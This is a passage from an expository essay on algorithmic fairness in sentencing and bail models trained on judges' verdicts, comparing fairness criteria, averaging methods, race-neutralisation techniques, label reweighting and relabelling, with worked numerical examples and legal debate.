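| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Released by the court | 50 | 20 |
| Predicted to be released, correctly | 40 | 16 |
| Predicted to be released, wrongly | 10 | 16 |
| Share of release predictions that are right | 80% | 50% |

This model satisfies equalized odds but fails demographic parity, because it predicts release for 50 people in one group and 32 in the other. It also fails predictive parity, which requires predictions to be right equally often in both groups. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that no model can satisfy every measure of fairness except in highly unusual circumstances, such as equal base rates.

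Another exception is a perfect model, with $t$ = 100% and $f$ = 0, which satisfies both equalized odds and predictive parity whatever the base rates are. When the labels are verdicts, a perfect model copies the court exactly. If judges release 80% of group 1 and 60% of group 2 in identical cases, a model that reproduces every decision passes both tests and keeps the whole 20-point gap. A demographic parity test would flag this gap, but it would also flag a gap caused by differences between cases that the law requires judges to consider.

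A model that makes the right decisions can also fail these measures. Suppose 60 of 100 defendants in group 1 and 50 of 100 in group 2 deserve release, and the court releases all 60 in group 1 but only 40 of the 50 in group 2. A model that releases exactly the defendants who deserve it fails demographic parity because it releases 60 in group 1 and 50 in group 2. It also fails equalized odds because, of the defendants the court jailed, it releases none of the 40 in group 1 but 10 of the 60 in group 2. It satisfies equal opportunity because it releases everyone the court released.

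*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves a general version of this. If some members of one group who deserve a favourable label randomly get an unfavourable one, then, under certain conditions, the most accurate model that satisfies equal opportunity is the correct one. Equalized odds and demographic parity don't guarantee this. Equalized odds can work, though, for a different kind of bias, in which deserving members of the group are missing from the data.

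It matters that the errors are random. Suppose the ten people wrongly jailed in group 2 were the only people in that group charged with drug offences. A model could then learn to jail that group's drug defendants. It would match every court decision and satisfy equal opportunity while repeating the injustice.

### Is an average neutral?

Averaging over judges to remove noise needs no fairness criterion, but it isn't neutral, because the result depends on which kind of average is used. If three judges would sentence the same defendant to 12, 12 and 60 months, the mean is 28 months and the median is 12.

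Whether the model predicts 28 or 12 months depends on the training objective. Squared error leads it to the mean, 28, as in the earlier examples. If the developer minimizes absolute error instead, the total error is 64 for a prediction of 28 and 48 for a prediction of 12, so the model learns to predict 12, which is 16 months shorter.

Both answers rest on assumptions about the judges. The median makes sense if the third judge is an eccentric whose views shouldn't affect other judges' cases. The mean gives every judge some influence, which makes sense if each has a reasonable view of what the crime deserves. However, it produces a sentence that none of them would have given. If the third judge is the only one who noticed how badly the victim was hurt, both the median and the mean are too low.

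The median also removes a prejudice held by a minority of judges but applies a majority's prejudice in full, while the mean includes part of the prejudice in both cases. Suppose all three judges give 24 months to group 1. If one of them adds 12 months for group 2, the mean for group 2 is 28 months and the median is 24. If two of them add 12 months, the mean is 32 and the median is 36.

Even a difference in severity may reflect values more than noise. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe strict judges as more willing to jail people who wouldn't have offended, and lenient judges as more willing to release people who will. On this view, averaging their decisions produces a compromise between two policies, and the result depends on which judges sit on the court. If a fourth judge joined the three above and also favoured 60 months, the mean would rise from 28 to 36 even though nobody had argued for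 a harsher policy.

### Keeping race in the estimate

Deleting race from the data can leave its effect in other inputs. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method that does the opposite. The developer includes race while estimating the model, then gives everyone the same value for race when making predictions. In the linear model of sentences from the discussion of the Malaysian tool, $S = a + bG + kX + e$, the first step keeps the defendant's group, $G$, so the weight $k$ on having no job no longer absorbs any of the effect of race. The second step predicts

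$\hat S = a + b\bar G + kX$

where $\bar G$ is group 2's share of all defendants. Two people who differ only in race now get the same prediction.

In the earlier example, judges gave 10 months to group 1 and 15 to group 2, whether or not defendants had jobs. The first step estimates $b$ as 5 and $k$ as zero. If the groups are the same size, the second step then predicts 12.5 months for everyone.

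| Model | Group 1 average, months | Group 2 average, months |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 10 | 15 |
| Race deleted | 11.6 | 13.4 |
| Race included, then set to its average | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Estimated from group 1 only | 10 | 10 |
| Estimated from group 2 only | 15 | 15 |

Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, also discuss the last two rows. They call the fourth the "minorities-as-whites" algorithm because it learns from white people's records and applies the result to everyone. The last three methods all close the gap completely, but their sentences differ by up to 5 months. The fourth row is right if the extra time for group 2 was an unjust penalty, and the fifth is right if judges were unduly lenient to group 1, but the data are the same in both cases.

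Yang and Dobbie tested the two methods by predicting who would miss court in 264,379 cases of men released before trial in New York City. Every input they tried, including age, charge and criminal record, was correlated with race, so removing all the proxies would have left nothing to predict with.

They then simulated releasing half of these defendants. When they deleted race from the model, 69.5% of those released were Black. When they included race and then averaged over it, the share rose to 70.4%. They estimate that using the second method across the city would have led to the release of about 3,500 more Black defendants over five years, with 76 more missed appearances.

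The choice of training group also changed how individual inputs affected the predictions. Other things equal, defendants facing a property charge were 1.3 percentage points less likely to miss court in the data for all defendants, but 2.6 points more likely in the data for white defendants alone. A developer who adopts the minorities-as-whites method would therefore count a property charge against Black defendants, although in the full data it is associated with a slightly lower risk of missing court.

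Yang and Dobbie argue for learning from white defendants partly because biased policing is less likely to have distorted their criminal records. This may give a better estimate of how much each conviction should count, but it doesn't change the number of convictions on a Black defendant's record. If heavier policing gave a Black defendant two convictions where a white defendant with the same conduct would have one, the model still counts both.

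In the bail data, the effect of race is a difference in how often people missed court, so ignoring it makes predictions somewhat less accurate. In sentencing data, by contrast, $b$ is meant to be the extra time judges gave because of race, and removing it could bring sentences closer to the law. But $b$ also includes the effect of any legally relevant fact that is missing from the data and more common in one group. If group 2's crimes more often involved weapons, and the records don't mention weapons, the method removes part of a difference that the law requires.

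### How many months to remove

The developer also needs a list of legally relevant factors. Suppose group 2's sentences are 10 months longer on average. The gap is 6 months among defendants with the same criminal record, and 3 months among those with the same record and the same charge. (Studies of real courts show similar declines.)

| Factors the developer accepts as legitimate | Months to remove | Months left in place |
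|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| Criminal record | 6 | 4 |
| Criminal record and charge | 3 | 7 |

These figures don't show the gap for someone who trusts the charge but not the record. Prosecutors often consider a person's record when choosing a charge, so the two overlap, and the developer would have to estimate the gap again with only the charge held constant.

Pope and Sydnor's method can remove the last 3 months while the model keeps using both factors. Removing 6 months is harder. The developer could drop the charge from the inputs, but the model would then ignore what the defendant was accused of. The alternative is to take a further 3 months off every sentence in group 2, which would give two defendants with identical files different sentences because of their race. Past a certain point, the developer can't equalize the groups' average sentences and still treat identical files the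 same.

Pope and Sydnor classified inputs as socially acceptable, socially unacceptable or contentious. Yang and Dobbie considered that classification too subjective and treated every correlate of race alike. Their model still gives weight to a criminal record as far as it predicts the outcome among people of the same race, and that is also a judgment about how criminal records should count. *Impartial Predictive Modeling* describes the research as having reached an impasse over which differences count as explained and which as discrimination, and notes that the sensitive traits come from outside the model. Statistics can show how the results change with the choice of traits, but can't determine which traits to choose.

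### Reweighting the verdicts

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, leave the labels unchanged but make some of them count for more in training. They assume that unbiased labels exist, that these satisfy a fairness criterion the developer has chosen, and that the recorded labels are as close to them as a given amount of bias allows. It follows that

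$y_{\text{true}}(y \mid x) \propto y_{\text{bias}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda c(x,y)}$

Here $x$ is the case, $y$ is the decision, $y_{\text{bias}}$ and $y_{\text{true}}$ give the probabilities of that decision with and without the bias, $c$ expresses the fairness criterion, and $\lambda$ measures the bias. Weighting each case based on the last factor has the same effect as training on unbiased labels, apart from a shift in how common each kind of case is. The algorithm finds $\lambda$ by repeatedly training a model, checking whether its predictions meet the criterion, and adjusting the weights.

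Suppose courts release 60 of 100 people in group 1 and 40 of 100 in group 2, and the developer chooses demographic parity. In group 2, counting each release 1.5 times as heavily as each refusal gives 40 × 1.5 = 60 releases against 60 refusals, a release rate of 50%. In group 1, counting each refusal 1.5 times as heavily as each release also gives 50%. Demographic parity requires only equal rates, so the developer could also satisfy it by counting group 2's releases 2.25 times as heavily and leaving group 1 alone, which would put both groups at 60%.

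Under demographic parity, the method also assumes that bias affects everyone in a group alike, so the correction multiplies their odds of release by the same number. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises a 50% chance to 60% and a 90% chance to 93%. If judges were biased only in drug cases, the correction would be too small for those cases and would alter theft cases that the courts had decided fairly.

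Jiang and Nachum's clearest success was on images of handwritten digits. They changed the labels on 20% of the training images to "2" and told the algorithm that the digit 2 should make up 10% of its predictions. A model trained on the corrupted labels got 88.2% of the test images right. Reweighting raised this to 96.2%, close to the 97.9% for a model trained on the correct labels.

The test worked because the researchers knew that about a tenth of the digits were 2s. Nobody has a comparable figure for how many defendants courts ought to release. When the researchers used data on defendants that COMPAS had scored, imposing demographic parity cut the gap in predicted reoffending from 20 percentage points to under 2 and raised the error rate from 31% to 35%. They measured errors against the recorded labels, so if those labels are biased, as the method assumes, the higher error rate doesn't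 show whether the model got better or worse.

### Asking people for new labels

A developer who distrusts verdicts could pay people to label the cases again. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that the labels depend on how the question is asked. They wrote simple rules for clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments, and chose 2,000 images or short texts for each. One group of participants read the rule and decided whether each item broke it. Another group never saw the rule and only reported whether each of three features was present, such as high sugar content in a meal. The researchers then counted an item as a violation if any feature was present. Each item got 20 labels of each kind.

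When people only reported facts, their answers implied more violations than other people found when judging directly, even though the rule banned exactly those features. The difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and less than 8 for clothing and comments. Telling the people who reported facts what the judgment was for, such as whether clothes suited an office or school, didn't remove the difference. Models trained on the factual labels found violations more often than human judges of the rule did.

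A serious risk of extracting facts from case files and applying the law by computer is that the model might be harsher than people who read the same rule and the same facts. Verdicts at least record a direct judgment of whether someone broke the law.

It is less clear which labels are correct. Balagopalan and colleagues take the direct judgments as the target. A strict reader of the rule might prefer the factual labels, because the people who judged directly were making exceptions the rule doesn't contain. If people make those exceptions more readily for members of one group, training on their judgments would bring back the kind of bias the developer was trying to avoid. With 20 labels for each item, the developer can at least measure how much people disagree, which isn't possible from a court record with one verdict per case.

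*NormWorlds-CF* (2026) uses no human labels. It states the facts and rules of invented cases in a formal language, and a program works out the answers, so the labels contain no noise and no labeller's prejudice. But someone still has to write the rules, and the program would apply the old cocaine law, with its 100-to-1 ratio, without error. Because the cases are invented, the answers also don't correct the label on any real case.

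### Whether a thin standard is enough

Arguably, nobody can correct a verdict-trained AI without first deciding what the right verdicts are. Each method above needs a trusted group, a list of legitimate factors or a target rate, none of which the verdicts contain. Leaving the model alone also sets a standard, because it accepts the courts' average as correct.

The opposing argument is that people who disagree about the right sentence can still agree that race shouldn't change it. This standard compares two defendants without setting the length of either sentence. A judge who wants severe sentences and one who wants lenient ones can both accept it, as can someone who wants an AI to follow existing doctrine and someone who wants it to follow the law at its best. In the example with a 10-month gap, all three developers in the table would remove at least 3 months, and they disagree only about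 the other 7.

This argument succeeds for those 3 months, provided no unrecorded legal difference explains them. Developers can therefore start correcting a model before they settle every question about just punishment. But the agreement leaves open whether they should close the gap by lowering one group's sentences or raising the other's. They could keep the average sentence unchanged, as setting race to its average does, but this may lengthen some sentences that were right.

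People who agree that race should be irrelevant still disagree about what that requires. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, warn that US law may forbid many fairness corrections. In university admissions cases, courts have increasingly demanded individual consideration and rejected fixed numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose. On this reading, treating race as irrelevant means not using it at all, even to undo a bias.

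Yang and Dobbie reply that the law prohibits treating people differently because of race. Their methods use race to estimate the model but not to make the prediction, so two people who differ only in race get the same result. This seems the better reading of the principle, since deleting race as an input can leave much of its effect in place. This reading wouldn't cover the further discount for group 2 that removes 6 months, because race changes the individual result there.

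In *Proxy Discrimination After SFFA*, written after the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions, Fagan (2025) suggests that lawmakers could cap how strongly an input may act as a proxy for race. A cap would give developers a clear rule and let legislators choose the standard. Legislators would still have to decide how strong a proxy is acceptable for an input like a criminal record, which courts have good reasons to use.

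The thin standard works less well for other traits. Few people think race should ever lengthen a sentence, but it is harder to say whether sex should affect one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that risk tools which treat women like men can overestimate women's chance of reoffending. A model that ignored sex would then be harsher on women than their behaviour warrants, so treating sex as irrelevant would conflict with treating people accurately.

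### The same error everywhere

Any correction will leave some mistakes, and a single model repeats them in every court that uses it. Suppose judges' sentences are right on average, with a standard deviation of 6 months, while a model's sentences are always 2 months too long. The mean squared error is 36 for the judges and 4 for the model, so the model is much more accurate. But over 10,000 defendants, the model adds 20,000 months of undeserved prison, while the judges' errors nearly cancel out in total.

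That cancellation does little to help a defendant who gets an extra year while someone else gets a year too little. On accuracy alone, the model in this example is the better choice. There are stronger reasons to worry about replacing many judges with one model.

Variety among judges gives people another chance. Suppose a judge wrongly refuses parole to 10% of the prisoners who deserve it, and each prisoner can apply three times before different judges. If the judges' mistakes are independent, only 1 deserving prisoner in 1,000 is refused all three times. A model with the same 10% error rate, given the same file each time, repeats its mistakes and refuses 100 in 1,000 all three times. Real judges' mistakes aren't fully independent, especially if they read earlier refusals.

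Disagreement between judges also helps researchers find mistakes. The New York bail studies could check strict judges' decisions only because lenient judges had released similar defendants. If one model had decided every case, nobody would have learned how the people it always jailed would have behaved if released.

The uniformity of algorithms can also make bias easier to detect and correct. Kim and Eisler (2026) point out that an algorithm applies the same criteria to every input, which produces unusually clean statistical evidence of bias. An auditor can change one fact and run the model again, which nobody can do with a judge, and a developer who finds a fault can fix it in every court at once. But an audit requires access to the model, which courts may keep confidential, as Malaysia's do.

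Comparing groups would also miss some of the harm. Kim and Eisler separate skew, in which outcomes differ between protected groups, from convergence, and their essay deals only with skew. A model that adds 2 months to everyone's sentence creates no gap between groups. To catch that kind of error, a court could have several judges decide each case in a random sample without seeing the model's answer. Their sentences would show where the model departs from current practice, although the practice itself might be wrong.
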